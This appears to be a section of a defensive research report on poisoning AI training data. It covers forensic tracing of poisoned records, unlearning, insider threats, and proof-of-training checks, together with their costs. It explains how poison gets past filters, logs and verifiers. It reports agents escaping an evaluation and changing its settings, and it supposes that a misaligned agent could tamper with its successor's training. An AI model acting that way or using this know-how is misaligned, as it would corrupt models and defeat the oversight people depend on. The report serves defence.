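The idea of tracing poison after an attack goes back to Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, who believed theirs was the first such system for neural networks. They started from a single misclassified input and narrowed down the training data in rounds:

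1. Estimate how the model's last layer would change if it had learned nothing from each training example.
2. Divide the examples into two groups that would cause similar changes.
3. Adjust the model to forget one group, and check how confident it still is in the attacker's wrong answer.
4. If the confidence has not fallen, treat that group as innocent and set it aside. Repeat with the remaining examples until no more can be set aside.

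They tested the system on six attacks, using four collections of pictures and one of malware. At least 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned (its precision), and it identified at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples (its recall). The largest test, with 2.6 million pictures of faces, took about three and a half hours. An influence function scored less than 69% on both measures for a small picture collection, and had not finished on a larger one after 15 days. Four countermeasures against the system reduced its precision and recall by less than four percentage points.

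These results are less reassuring for a large corpus with few poisoned records. The tests of ordinary backdoors poisoned a tenth of the training data. On the small picture collection, the system found about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean ones. At the same error rates, it would find 247 of account 417's 250 poisoned records but also flag about 5,500 clean ones, so only about 4% of the records it flagged would be poisoned.

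Counting accusations by account solves this problem, as it did for a detector's flags. The false accusations average about one per account, while account 417 has nearly 250. Shan and colleagues say that their method also needs provenance logs to trace poisoned examples to the person or weak point responsible.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes FLForensics, a system that starts from a misclassified input and identifies the participants behind the attack. It is built for federated learning, in which each participant trains on its own data and sends in only the resulting changes to the model, so an investigator may never see the data. Jia and colleagues prove that FLForensics can identify these participants accurately under a formal definition of poisoning, and they report success on five datasets. Hospitals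 that train a shared model without sharing patients' records could use a similar system.

### Recalling everything built on the data

Once the evidence points to account 417, the developer can run a forward query from its deposit to trace the datasets and models derived from it. By then, the poison may have spread to many of them.

| What the query might find | What to do with it | Where the trail could break |
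|---|---|---|
| Filtered and shuffled training files | Remove every record from the account and rebuild the files | The developer mixed accounts without keeping links for each record |
| The developer's own models | Withdraw or repair them | A run log does not name the exact version of the data |
| Models that other laboratories fine-tuned | Notify the laboratories and publish a warning | Nobody recorded who downloaded the model |
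| Sequences that a poisoned model generated | Flag them in any corpus that includes them | The depositor did not say that a model had generated them |
| Published predictions or designs | Check them again with a repaired model | The paper names the model but not its version |

Many of these items will be harmless. A laboratory may have fine-tuned the model for a task in which the trigger never appears, or the model may have been trained on too few poisoned records to learn from them. Lineage identifies every item that could be affected, but further testing is needed to determine which ones are.

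Repositories can withdraw a deposit but not the copies people have already made. When GenBank suppresses a record, it disappears from ordinary searches, but anyone with the accession number can still retrieve it, which preserves evidence for investigators. But a developer who downloaded the record earlier may never hear about the change. One remedy would be a signed public list of recalled deposits, which training software could check against its own lineage records before each run.

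### Retraining and rollback

Retraining the model without account 417's data removes its influence completely, provided that no other poison remains. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, then removed 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained the model, but the harmful effects remained. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the new model learns the same trigger from the examples that nobody identified.

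This is a strong argument for deleting the whole account. If attribution finds only 200 of the 250 poisoned records, deleting just those would leave 50 in the corpus. The developer should also look for other accounts connected to account 417 before paying for a new training run.

Retraining takes less computation if the developer has planned for it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) describes a method called SISA, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those whose data has changed. Like splitting and voting, SISA works best if each account's records stay together, because removing an account would then mean retraining only one model. However, a foundation model is normally a single model, so SISA would not normally apply to it.

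Another option is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and continue from there with clean data. This requires a record of which batches contained the poison. But developers usually shuffle their data. If the 250 poisoned records were scattered at random over 10,000 batches, the first would appear after about 40 batches on average, so a clean checkpoint would save only 0.4% of the training.

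Rollback is much more useful when the poison enters late in training. If it came in with the fine-tuning data, the pre-trained model is a clean checkpoint. A developer could also train on data from long-established accounts first and new ones last, which would keep most checkpoints free of data from unknown depositors. But the DNA and protein experiments suggest that poison can be more effective late in training, so this order might reduce the retraining needed to repair the model but also make the attack easier.

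### Does unlearning remove poison?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch. Researchers developed it largely to comply with privacy laws, which can entitle people to have their data deleted. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model. They made the task easier than it would be in practice by giving each method an exact list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training effort.

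None of the methods removed every kind of poison. The simplest, which continues training on the clean data, worked fairly well against an attack that lowered overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned pictures out of 50,000, it raised the classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after full retraining. It generally failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even though the model's overall accuracy was good. Two other methods left the classifier no better than random guessing in the accuracy test.

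Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing their effect takes more work. The second is that poisoned examples move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data does not reverse the change. The second explanation fits backdoors, since clean data seldom contains the trigger.

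A developer who relies on the usual test could easily conclude wrongly that unlearning had worked. That test, which comes from privacy research, measures whether an outsider can tell that a particular example was in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on it but left traces of the poison that a more sensitive test detected. The developer of the DNA model should at least retest it with the known motif in many different contexts.

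Some results are more encouraging. A method called SSD weakens the parameters that matter much more to the poisoned examples than to the rest of the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD removed a simple backdoor from a classifier when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD was among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it did not remove their subtler poisons. *MUBox* (2025), a broader comparison of unlearning methods, also finds that success varies greatly with the type of attack.

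Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that carefully chosen data can make some unlearning methods much slower. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack that takes effect only after the attacker asks the developer to remove some of the data. For now, unlearning is best treated as a stopgap until the developer can retrain.

### Would traceability deter anyone?

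Shan and colleagues argue that forensics can discourage attacks because an attacker has to escape detection every time. Their experiments measure how well they can trace poison, but don't test whether the prospect of being traced changes anyone's behaviour. The case for deterrence therefore rests on reasoning, supported by what is known about scientific misconduct.

An attacker has reason to worry only if the attack is likely to be noticed, traced to a real person and punished. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 25%. Multiplied together, they give a 5% chance of punishment, so the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain from the attack to outweigh it. Provenance mainly improves the chance of tracing the attacker, and doubling that to 80% would raise the overall chance of punishment only to 10%.

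The link between an account and a person is often weak. Submitters to NCBI can sign in with a Google, Microsoft or ORCID account. ORCID gives researchers a permanent identifier, which helps distinguish people with the same name, but anyone can register for one, and registration does not prove that the person works in a laboratory. An attacker who wanted 50 accounts would have to invent 50 plausible researchers. This would be tedious but inexpensive, especially if an AI model wrote the biographies.

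A repository could ask for stronger proof of identity, such as confirmation from a university. This would make false identities harder to create, but it would also burden independent researchers and small laboratories, including many in poorer countries. The repository could instead accept everyone's deposits and publish how it checked each depositor's identity. Developers could then limit how much data they take from unverified accounts.

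A stolen account is more dangerous in one respect, because the evidence leads to an innocent person. If an intruder used account 417, its owner could face an accusation backed by accurate attribution, complete lineage and a valid signature. Shan and colleagues stress precision for this reason, but identifying poisoned records more precisely cannot show who used the account. Investigators should treat the account as a lead and check sign-in records, the original laboratory notebooks and the physical samples. Repositories could also email the account's owner and institution after every deposit, so that the owner can report any they did not make.

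Even when the depositor's identity is clear, penalties can be slow. In one case of research fraud, crystallographers challenged a structure in the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, in 2007. Two years later, the University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded that about a dozen structures from the same researcher were probably fabricated. In 2018, 11 years after the first public challenge, the US Office of Research Integrity banned the researcher from receiving federal funding for ten years.

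Some attackers have little to fear from exposure. Banerjee and Aarne list foreign governments, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with AI systems. A government is unlikely to hand over its own operatives, and they would not much mind losing a repository account. Other attackers want the credit. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards, and Pliny helped write an account of the attack.

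Deterrence should work best on people who have a career and reputation to lose and an employer who can discipline them. Many of these people work at the laboratories, repositories and companies that handle the data, and some have access to the records that would identify them if they poisoned it.

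## What can a trusted insider still do?

Most of the defences described so far put somebody between the attacker and the model, such as a curator who screens deposits, an engineer who runs the filter or an operator who keeps the log. Insiders, meaning people or AI agents with legitimate access to the data, the training code or the provenance records, are the hardest case for provenance because they may hold one of these roles themselves.

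In the invented corpus, a curator could approve a poisoned deposit and sign the approval with a valid key. An engineer could leave a step out of the record. Someone could change the filtering instead of the data, for instance by lowering the filter's quality threshold. Someone could also alter the software that writes the record so that it signs false entries, which hashes and witnesses would then protect as well as true ones. Designers often assume that this last case will not occur. VAMP, for example, is secure only if its own servers and ledger are secure.

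### What a signature shows about each role

| Role | Possible abuse | What a signed record would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data depositor | Submits false measurements under a real name | Which account submitted the file, when, and whether anyone has changed it since | Whether the experiment happened as described |
| Curator | Approves a bad deposit or overrules a warning | Who approved the deposit, and which warnings that person overruled | Whether the curator was dishonest or mistaken |
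| Pipeline engineer | Changes a filter, the mix of data or the recording software | Which version of each program ran, and with what settings | Anything done outside the recorded route, or after tampering with the recorder |
| Executive | Orders an exception or has a control switched off | That an authorised person approved the exception | The real reason for it, and any pressure on the staff who signed |

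The record is most useful against the depositor, who has no control over how the developer keeps it. It can also help detect a malicious curator if it covers all the curators' decisions. One bad approval looks like an honest mistake, but if ten curators share the work and one approved eight of the ten deposits that later proved to be poisoned, an auditor has good reason to investigate. Engineers and executives are harder to check because they may control the recording system.

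Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attack AI systems, though less likely than foreign governments. The two groups overlap, since an intelligence service can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. They also worry about junior engineers, who work directly with training data and model parameters and attract less attention than executives.

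This analysis concerns companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where different people usually hold these roles. In a small laboratory, one postdoctoral researcher may collect the data, curate it and train the model. All the signatures in the record would then come from the same person.

### Why insiders matter most in fine-tuning

An outsider who poisons public pre-training data cannot be sure that the poison will survive filtering or that the developer will select it for training. Fine-tuning offers an insider more control. According to Banerjee and Aarne, most of the data that AI companies use after pre-training comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires inside access. One exception is user feedback, such as "thumbs up" ratings, which outsiders can manipulate if the company trains on it. An insider can also study the company's filters and prepare data that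 will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check private data less carefully than web data because they expect attacks to come from the internet.

Scientific models fit this description only partly. The ClinVar variants and BRCA1 labels in the DNA experiments are public, so anyone who can alter the source could poison a model fine-tuned on them. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own patients' records is closer to the company's position. Privacy keeps outside attackers away from those records, but also outside scientists who might notice something wrong with the data.

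*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from the nonprofit Forethought, suggests that an attacker with access to a partly trained model might also be able to produce innocent-looking data tailored to that model. It recommends accepting data generated midway through training only if the company has tracked and vetted its provenance.

### Motives and penalties

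Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, personal grievance and recruitment by a foreign power as possible motives. The Poison Fountain project, launched in January 2026, is an example of an ideological motive. Its organisers ask website owners to link to faulty code, hoping that AI companies will collect it as training data. They regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and write that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

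*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies, based on an anonymous source who spoke to *The Register*. The security news site Red Hot Cyber, citing the same outlet, reports that five people run the project and only some of them work at such companies. The project's method requires no inside access, but if the claim about its members is true, some people who build AI models also want to damage them.

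In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for writing and altering code that disrupted colleagues' model training. He seems to have acted partly out of grievance, as the company said he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. 杨 (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* that a court treated the matter as a breach of contract, not a crime, and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about US$70,000). ByteDance had asked for 8 million yuan and has appealed, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

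Another Chinese insider, an engineer in Beijing, received a much heavier penalty for deleting 89 terabytes of his company's AI models and training data to make room for private work. In June 2026, an appeal court upheld his prison sentence of five years and ten months, as 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026) reports. The deletion was easy to prove because the files were gone, but prosecutors would find it harder to show that someone had chosen a slightly worse filter on purpose.

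US law is also uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne note that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested it against an employee who subverted a model through authorised access.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent that cleans data, writes filters or launches training runs has much the same access as an engineer. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, could tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They judged that current models probably could not do this but might soon be able to. OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), that in July 2026 its agents broke out of an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and into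 the company's internal research systems, where five of them changed evaluation settings.

An agent with trusted access can also end up acting for someone else. If it reads a deposit's description and follows an instruction hidden there, the depositor is in effect using the agent's access.

Every agent should have its own account and signing key so that its decisions can be identified in the record. If an agent works through Mira's account, its entries will be in her name, and neither she nor an auditor could easily separate her decisions from the agent's. The key should also allow only what the agent's task requires. For example, an agent that screens deposits doesn't need to edit the log of its own decisions, so its key should not permit that.

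### Two-person approval

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies require more than one person to approve changes to datasets, updates to filters and the release of a model. A second approval works best when the change is small enough for the second person to understand. If Mira lowers the quality threshold, a colleague has only one number to question. But a colleague asked to confirm a curator's approval of 2,000 new records would have to review them all, and may simply trust the curator. Even a careful reviewer would probably approve data as inconspicuous as Phantom Transfer's.

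Requiring a second person to approve each change protects better if the developer assigns that person at random. Suppose one employee in 500 would take part in an attack. Only about one random pair in 250,000 would then consist of two willing attackers. That figure doesn't hold if employees can pick their own reviewers, because an attacker would pick an accomplice or someone who never asks questions. Reviewers must also be free to refuse, and they may not be when an executive wants the change.

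Two copies of the same AI model should not count as two reviewers, since an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. A model from a different developer would be a better second reviewer, and a person would be better still for the few changes that affect the whole corpus.

### Separate control of the log

The people who run a pipeline should not also administer its log. If someone else controlled the log, Mira could still leave a step unrecorded, but she couldn't remove an entry afterwards. Dahme proposes a similar separation for the data itself, in which each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. If someone changes the records between filtering and training, the signature check fails and shows where the change happened. The check doesn't detect tampering with the filter itself, because the filter's signature will match whatever it produces.

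Outside witnesses also protect the log against executives, who have authority over every employee but can't control the witnesses' copies of the root hash. Witnesses can't help with an event that nobody logged.

Comparing record counts can reveal some of those missing events. Suppose the filter's signed output for account 417 contains 1,940 records, but the training files contain 2,190 records from that account. The extra 250 must have arrived by a route the log does not show. This check takes little effort, and an insider would have to falsify several records consistently to defeat it.

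Forethought's note argues for tracking all training data in a tamper-proof way, so that nobody can insert untracked data. The author suspects that the leading AI companies currently rely on auditing the finished model and do not reliably prevent an insider from swapping it for another. The note describes itself as rough research.

Another proposal, from Banerjee and Aarne, is to divide the filtering stages among separate teams so that no single insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that this slows work down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who still see everything. It would also conflict with the normal scientific practice of publishing methods. The Evo 2 team, for example, published its filtering steps, which lets other researchers repeat the work but also lets an attacker study the filters.

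### Planted test samples

A developer can check whether a filter still works by planting samples that it should reject, which Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. Suppose an auditor adds 100 known bad records to the deposits awaiting review each month. If the filter catches 95 one month and 60 the next, the developer should find out why. The test does not rely on the log or on anyone's account of the filter, so it can reveal a change even if an insider has falsified the record of it.

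A narrow exception would be much harder to find. If an insider has exempted only account 417 from filtering, an auditor who plants samples in 50 of the 5,000 accounts at random has a 1% chance of including that account. Planting a sample in every account would find the exemption, provided the filter normally catches that kind of sample. The auditor could also plant more samples in accounts that have recently received special treatment, if the log records such exceptions.

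The people who run the filter should not know which records are samples, because they could then set it to catch only those. Someone outside the filtering team should keep a list of the samples, because any that get through must be removed before training. The samples should also be harmless enough that a forgotten one does not damage the model.

### Proof of training data

These controls monitor what people do to the data, but an insider could still train the model on something else and leave the official corpus untouched. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied how a developer could convince an outside verifier that a particular model came from the declared data. They call this a proof of training data, although they stress that their own method is a set of practical tests without a mathematical guarantee. It works roughly as follows:

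1. **Transcript.** The developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the training settings and a series of checkpoints saved during training.
2. **Random seed.** The developer must compute the seed from the hashes of all the training data, plus a random number. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one record would therefore produce a different order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints.
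3. **Memory.** A model is briefly better at predicting data it has just seen. The verifier looks for this effect in a small sample of the data from each stretch of training.
4. **Repetition.** The verifier looks for unusually large changes between checkpoints, then reruns a few stretches of training to see whether they end in nearly the same place.

The memory test compares the model's error on a declared record with its average error on data held out of training. Suppose the average error on held-out records stays at 3.00, while the error on the records declared for the seventh stretch falls from 2.99 before that stretch to 2.90 after it. The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on those records at the declared time.

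The last step uses short stretches of training because a full run is hard to repeat exactly. Small differences in how processors round numbers add up, so two untampered runs with the same data and settings can end with different parameters. Over a short stretch, the differences usually stay small enough for a meaningful comparison.

Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The seed and memory tests required 1.3% as much computation as the original training. These tests detected transcripts assembled from two different runs, checkpoints not produced by training, and stretches of training from which the researchers had secretly left out data.

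Secretly added data is harder to find, and it matters most for poisoning. The verifier can't test whether the model remembers a record without knowing the record exists. Rerunning a stretch of training revealed additions, including one that amounted to 5% of the data in that stretch, but the verifier has to choose the right stretch. The researchers say their method would miss a modest amount of data added to only a few stretches, and that it cannot yet spot inserted backdoors.

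### More frequent checks

A newer system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), checks individual updates, the small changes made to a model after each batch of data. It records a fingerprint of the model and the data at every update, then replays a random 1% of updates to see whether they match. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it lengthened training by at most 19% at the largest size. It almost always detected undeclared data spread evenly through training at the rates that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning.

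The chance of detection depends on how many updates an insider tampers with. If the system replays 1% of updates and 250 undeclared records affect 250 different updates, the chance that it replays at least one of those updates is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the records affect only ten updates, the chance falls to about 10%, although ten updates may be too few to plant a lasting backdoor. Replaying 10% of updates would raise that 10% chance to 65%, but would take more computation.

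The practical version of the system also assumes that the person training the model cannot copy, alter or imitate the program that signs the fingerprints. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make this difficult. An engineer with full control of the computer and plenty of time is still the person most likely to succeed.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a check designed for scientific projects, in which one scientist trains a model and another verifies it. The first scientist can experiment freely, but before any run that needs verification, they must publish a plan that fixes the dataset and settings. The verifier then reruns ten randomly chosen stretches of the training run and compares the results with checkpoints whose hashes the first scientist has already committed to a ledger. The researchers tested the method on small models, with up to 500,000 parameters,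 but did not build the ledger.

The method rejected all 405 runs in which the scientist had trained on falsified labels, because the verifier reran the stretches with the correct labels from the plan. If the labels in the plan's own dataset had been false, the rerun would have matched and the model would have passed. An insider who tampered with only one stretch would also have had a good chance of escaping detection, since the verifier would have picked that stretch only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run. The researchers leave the case of a dishonest verifier to future work.

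Most of these methods require the verifier to see the data, which presents another difficulty when the data are patients' records. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its inputs, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current versions as too computationally demanding for routine use with large models.

### Why a valid proof can accompany a poisoned model

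Suppose the developer of the invented corpus declares all 10 million records, including the 250 poisoned ones in account 417, and trains exactly as declared. The seed is correct, the model has memorized the right records at the right times, and every repeated stretch of training matches. The proof is valid, but it confirms only that the model learned from the declared records, and the poisoned ones among them have given it a backdoor.

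The declared code can also be harmful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that earlier work on proof of training data considered attackers who choose the data, the starting parameters or the checkpoints, but not attackers who exploit unusual behaviour in the code. A verifier who reruns such code will reproduce the harm and find that everything matches, so someone still has to read the code and understand what it does.

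Proof of training data limits an insider's options. A curator or engineer who wants to poison the model has to put the poison in the declared data, where detectors can examine it before training and investigators can find it afterwards. If the model misbehaves, the developer can search a complete list of its training data. Without the proof, that list might omit the record that would identify the responsible account, and attribution methods would search the wrong data.

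### How insiders have been caught

Known cases suggest that insiders can go undetected for a long time. Nguyen and colleagues cite an influential 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease. It passed peer review, and researchers built on it for years before most of its authors moved to retract it in 2024 over manipulated images.

In the ByteDance case, the intern says he stopped a colleague's programs about five times over roughly ten days, while former colleagues say the disruption affected two projects for about four months. In a longer account, described in 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the former team puts it at nearly five months and alleges that he took steps to mislead audits. He had not publicly answered those allegations when the article appeared in October 2026. ByteDance maintains that only one team's internal research was affected. If the colleagues are right, specialists took months to find the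 cause even though their training runs were visibly going wrong. They would have had less reason to search if a poisoned dataset had left training looking normal.

Software developers have faced a similar problem. In 2024, a volunteer released backdoored versions of XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, after spending more than two years earning the project's trust. The volunteer was an authorised maintainer, so the signatures on those releases were valid. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor about a month later, after noticing that logins took roughly half a second longer than usual. Some of the malicious code was in the released package but not in the project's public source code, so a provenance check that compared the two might have caught it sooner.

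Cases like these cannot show how often controls catch insiders, because nobody can count the insiders who were never caught. A developer can test its own controls more directly by authorising a few employees to attempt harmless tampering and recording how many attempts other staff notice. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise similar exercises, in which teams from the intelligence agencies would test AI companies' security and private specialists would try to poison the companies' models.

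## What does provenance cost for a foundation model?

The costs of provenance come from capturing the record while work is under way, storing it, checking it later, and the human labour these steps require. Computers can capture, store and check the record fairly cheaply, even for a very large model. Human labour costs much more, as does any defence that involves retraining the model.

### Capturing the record

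Systems that record files, settings and tasks barely slow training down. Souza and colleagues tested ProvLake on their seismic model by running eight training jobs at once on 48 graphics processors. The jobs took about 21.3 minutes. ProvLake added 8.6 seconds, or 0.67%, in its fastest configuration, which sent events to the provenance server in groups of 50. Smaller groups made the jobs about 7% slower. The record referred to files, but not to the individual images in each batch.

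Souza and colleagues tested Flowcept by running up to 100,000 tasks on 1,680 processor cores of the Summit supercomputer. The overhead was close to zero in most cases and 1.7% at worst. However, the tasks only waited for 1 or 30 seconds and used no training data, so the test measured only the overhead of recording that a task had run.

Padovani and colleagues used yProv4ML while training models of satellite images with up to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 128 graphics processors of the Frontier supercomputer. They report the size of a provenance file, but not how much the library slowed training. Storing the file's measurements in a compact scientific format instead of text reduced its size from 39.8 to 2.35 megabytes.

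Recording what AI agents do can also add little running time. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (2026) describes a platform that analyses plant images for scientists. Capturing every agent decision, conversation, model exchange, code run and supercomputer job added less than 1% to the total running time.

None of these tests measured the overhead of linking each training record to its source, though an investigator of poisoning would need those links most. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) added such links to 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia, containing 712 million tokens from 482,543 contributors. This slowed text preparation by 1.3% to 4.0% with Hugging Face Datasets, a widely used library, and by 2.1% to 19.0% with another tool, Datatrove. On source code from the Linux kernel, Datatrove ran up to 41.2% slower because the files were small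 and quick to process, so recording each one took a larger share of the total time. Short protein sequences might cause the same problem. OriginBlame also records only the original source and the final output, so it would not show which filters a page had passed through.

Software can sometimes work out the links without comparing the data before and after each step. If a program deletes rows 5 and 9 from a table, the remaining row numbers show where each row came from. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) reports that a system using this idea took less than two seconds to capture the provenance in each of three tests, the largest on census data.

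A developer may also want to know when the model saw each record. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, logged the use of individual pictures from CIFAR-10 over 100 passes through the data, using one NVIDIA T4 processor. Each pass took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, but the log grew to 1.2 gigabytes, more than six times the size of the pictures. On two sets of brain scans, from 871 and 582 people, each pass took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long, partly because the system also estimated how much each person's data had influenced the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't stop an operator who deliberately bypasses the logging.

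### Storing it

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens from 10 billion documents. At 4 bytes per token, the corpus takes up 60 terabytes. Training uses each document once over a million steps, so each step uses 10,000 documents.

A 32-byte hash for every document would take 320 gigabytes. A one-kilobyte record of each document's origin would add 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. One kilobyte is a reasonable guess but may be a little low, since the storage figures that Xue reports for Wikipedia work out at about 1.5 kilobytes per page. At that size, the records would take 15 terabytes, a quarter of the size of the corpus. A log of when the model saw each document would add about 2 terabytes per pass through the corpus, assuming each entry takes roughly 200 bytes, as it did for each picture in the CIFAR-10 test.

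Saving the model itself takes far more space. At 2 bytes per parameter, one copy is 2 terabytes, so saving a copy after each of the million steps would take 2 exabytes, or about 67,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. Saving one every thousand steps would take 2 petabytes. In practice these totals would be several times larger, because resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's running averages.

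The developer could instead save a hash of the model after every step, which would take only 32 megabytes in total. A hash can show whether a checkpoint that someone produces later is the original, but it cannot restore the model.

Recording everything the processors do would also be impractical. *Flare* (2025) reports that a standard profiling tool produced a 5.5-gigabyte log for every training step of a 70-billion-parameter model on 512 processors, which would come to 5.5 petabytes over a million steps. ByteDance's more selective monitor, described in *Mycroft* (2025), still collects about 3 terabytes a day from a job on 10,000 processors. The company keeps this data for one day, so it would be gone long before anyone noticed a backdoor. Engineers use these logs to find faults and delays, and the logs would not normally show which documents were in a batch.

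The most detailed provenance would link every parameter to the data that changed it. *ProvQML* (2026) does this for models small enough to train inside a database. In the largest test, capturing the links took 273 seconds, compared with 54 for training alone. Each training step of the trillion-parameter model would link every parameter to 10,000 documents, so a million steps would produce 10²² links, more than any storage system could hold.

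### What a random seed can replace

A list of the order in which the model saw the documents would take 80 gigabytes, at 8 bytes for each document's number. The developer can instead keep the random seed, the code and the exact version of the corpus, which are enough to work out which documents were in step 400,000 without doing any training. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) lists two open-source tools, t5x and seqio, that support this kind of repeatable data processing.

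A seed reproduces the order of the training data only if training went as planned. Engineers sometimes skip batches after the model's error jumps, or restart with a different number of processors after a hardware failure. The developer has to log each of these changes, because a single skipped batch can shift all the batches after it.

The seed also reproduces only the order of the data, not the model. To examine the model at step 400,500, the developer would load the step 400,000 checkpoint and repeat 500 steps. The result would probably be very close but not identical, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first,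 it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

Real processors keep more digits, but training adds up billions of numbers across thousands of processors, often in whatever order the results arrive. A new processor type or software version can also change the order. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training and may not work on different hardware.

### Checking it

A processor core that hashes 1.5 gigabytes a second would take about 11 hours to hash the 60-terabyte corpus. *snaproot* (2026) measured a lower speed, about 0.8 gigabytes a second, which would increase the time to 21 hours. A hundred cores at the higher speed could finish in seven minutes if the storage could deliver 150 gigabytes a second.

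Building a Merkle tree over the origin records would take a similar amount of time. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports adding about 163,000 entries per second in a test with 10,000 entries. At that speed, adding 10 billion entries would take 17 hours. The proof that one document belongs to the corpus would contain 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes.

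If the developer checks the corpus only once, someone could change a file between the check and the training run. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured the time and storage needed to check data every time it is loaded. With small batches on a 64-core processor, the checks took up 41% of the time spent loading and preparing pictures and 76% for short texts. Moving the work to a graphics processor reduced these shares to 13% and 5%. Storing a hash for every example added 5% to 6.5% to the size of the datasets. They also found that splitting the data among 128 signers instead of one made the checks only 15% slower, which is encouraging for a scientific corpus with many depositors.

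Secure hardware adds further overhead. Atlas causes a slowdown of up to 8%, which Spoczynski and colleagues attribute mostly to generating manifests. They suggest running full checks at the most important stages and lighter ones in between. An insider who knew this schedule would presumably attack at a stage with lighter checks.

### Testing one source at a time

Leaving out one source at a time takes about one extra training run per source, so testing 5,000 accounts takes about 5,000 runs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the trillion-parameter model. If the developer has 10,000 processors that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, one run takes about 260 days. Doing all 5,000 runs one after another would take more than 3,500 years.

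Smaller models make the test practical. Training 5,000 models with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each would take only 0.7% as much computation as the main run. The same number of short runs like those Meta used to judge data for Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, would take about 11% as much. But a small model may not learn everything that a large one does, and an accuracy test would still miss a dormant backdoor.

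The developer could also test accounts in groups. Leaving out each of 100 groups of 50 accounts in turn takes 100 runs, and testing each account in the worst group takes another 50. This finds a single bad account in 150 runs instead of 5,000, if its effect is large enough to notice among the 49 honest accounts in its group.

If the developer already knows the trigger, as in the earlier example of a DNA model with a planted 60-letter sequence, the search can be much faster. The developer trains a small model on data from half the accounts and tries the trigger. If it works, the poison is in that half. Otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeating this with the remaining accounts takes 13 runs to narrow 5,000 accounts to one. In later rounds, the developer can add data from accounts already cleared so that the model has enough to learn from. The search relies on the small model learning the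 backdoor and on all the poison being in one account. An attacker who spread the poison over 50 accounts could defeat the search, because each half might contain too little to plant the backdoor.

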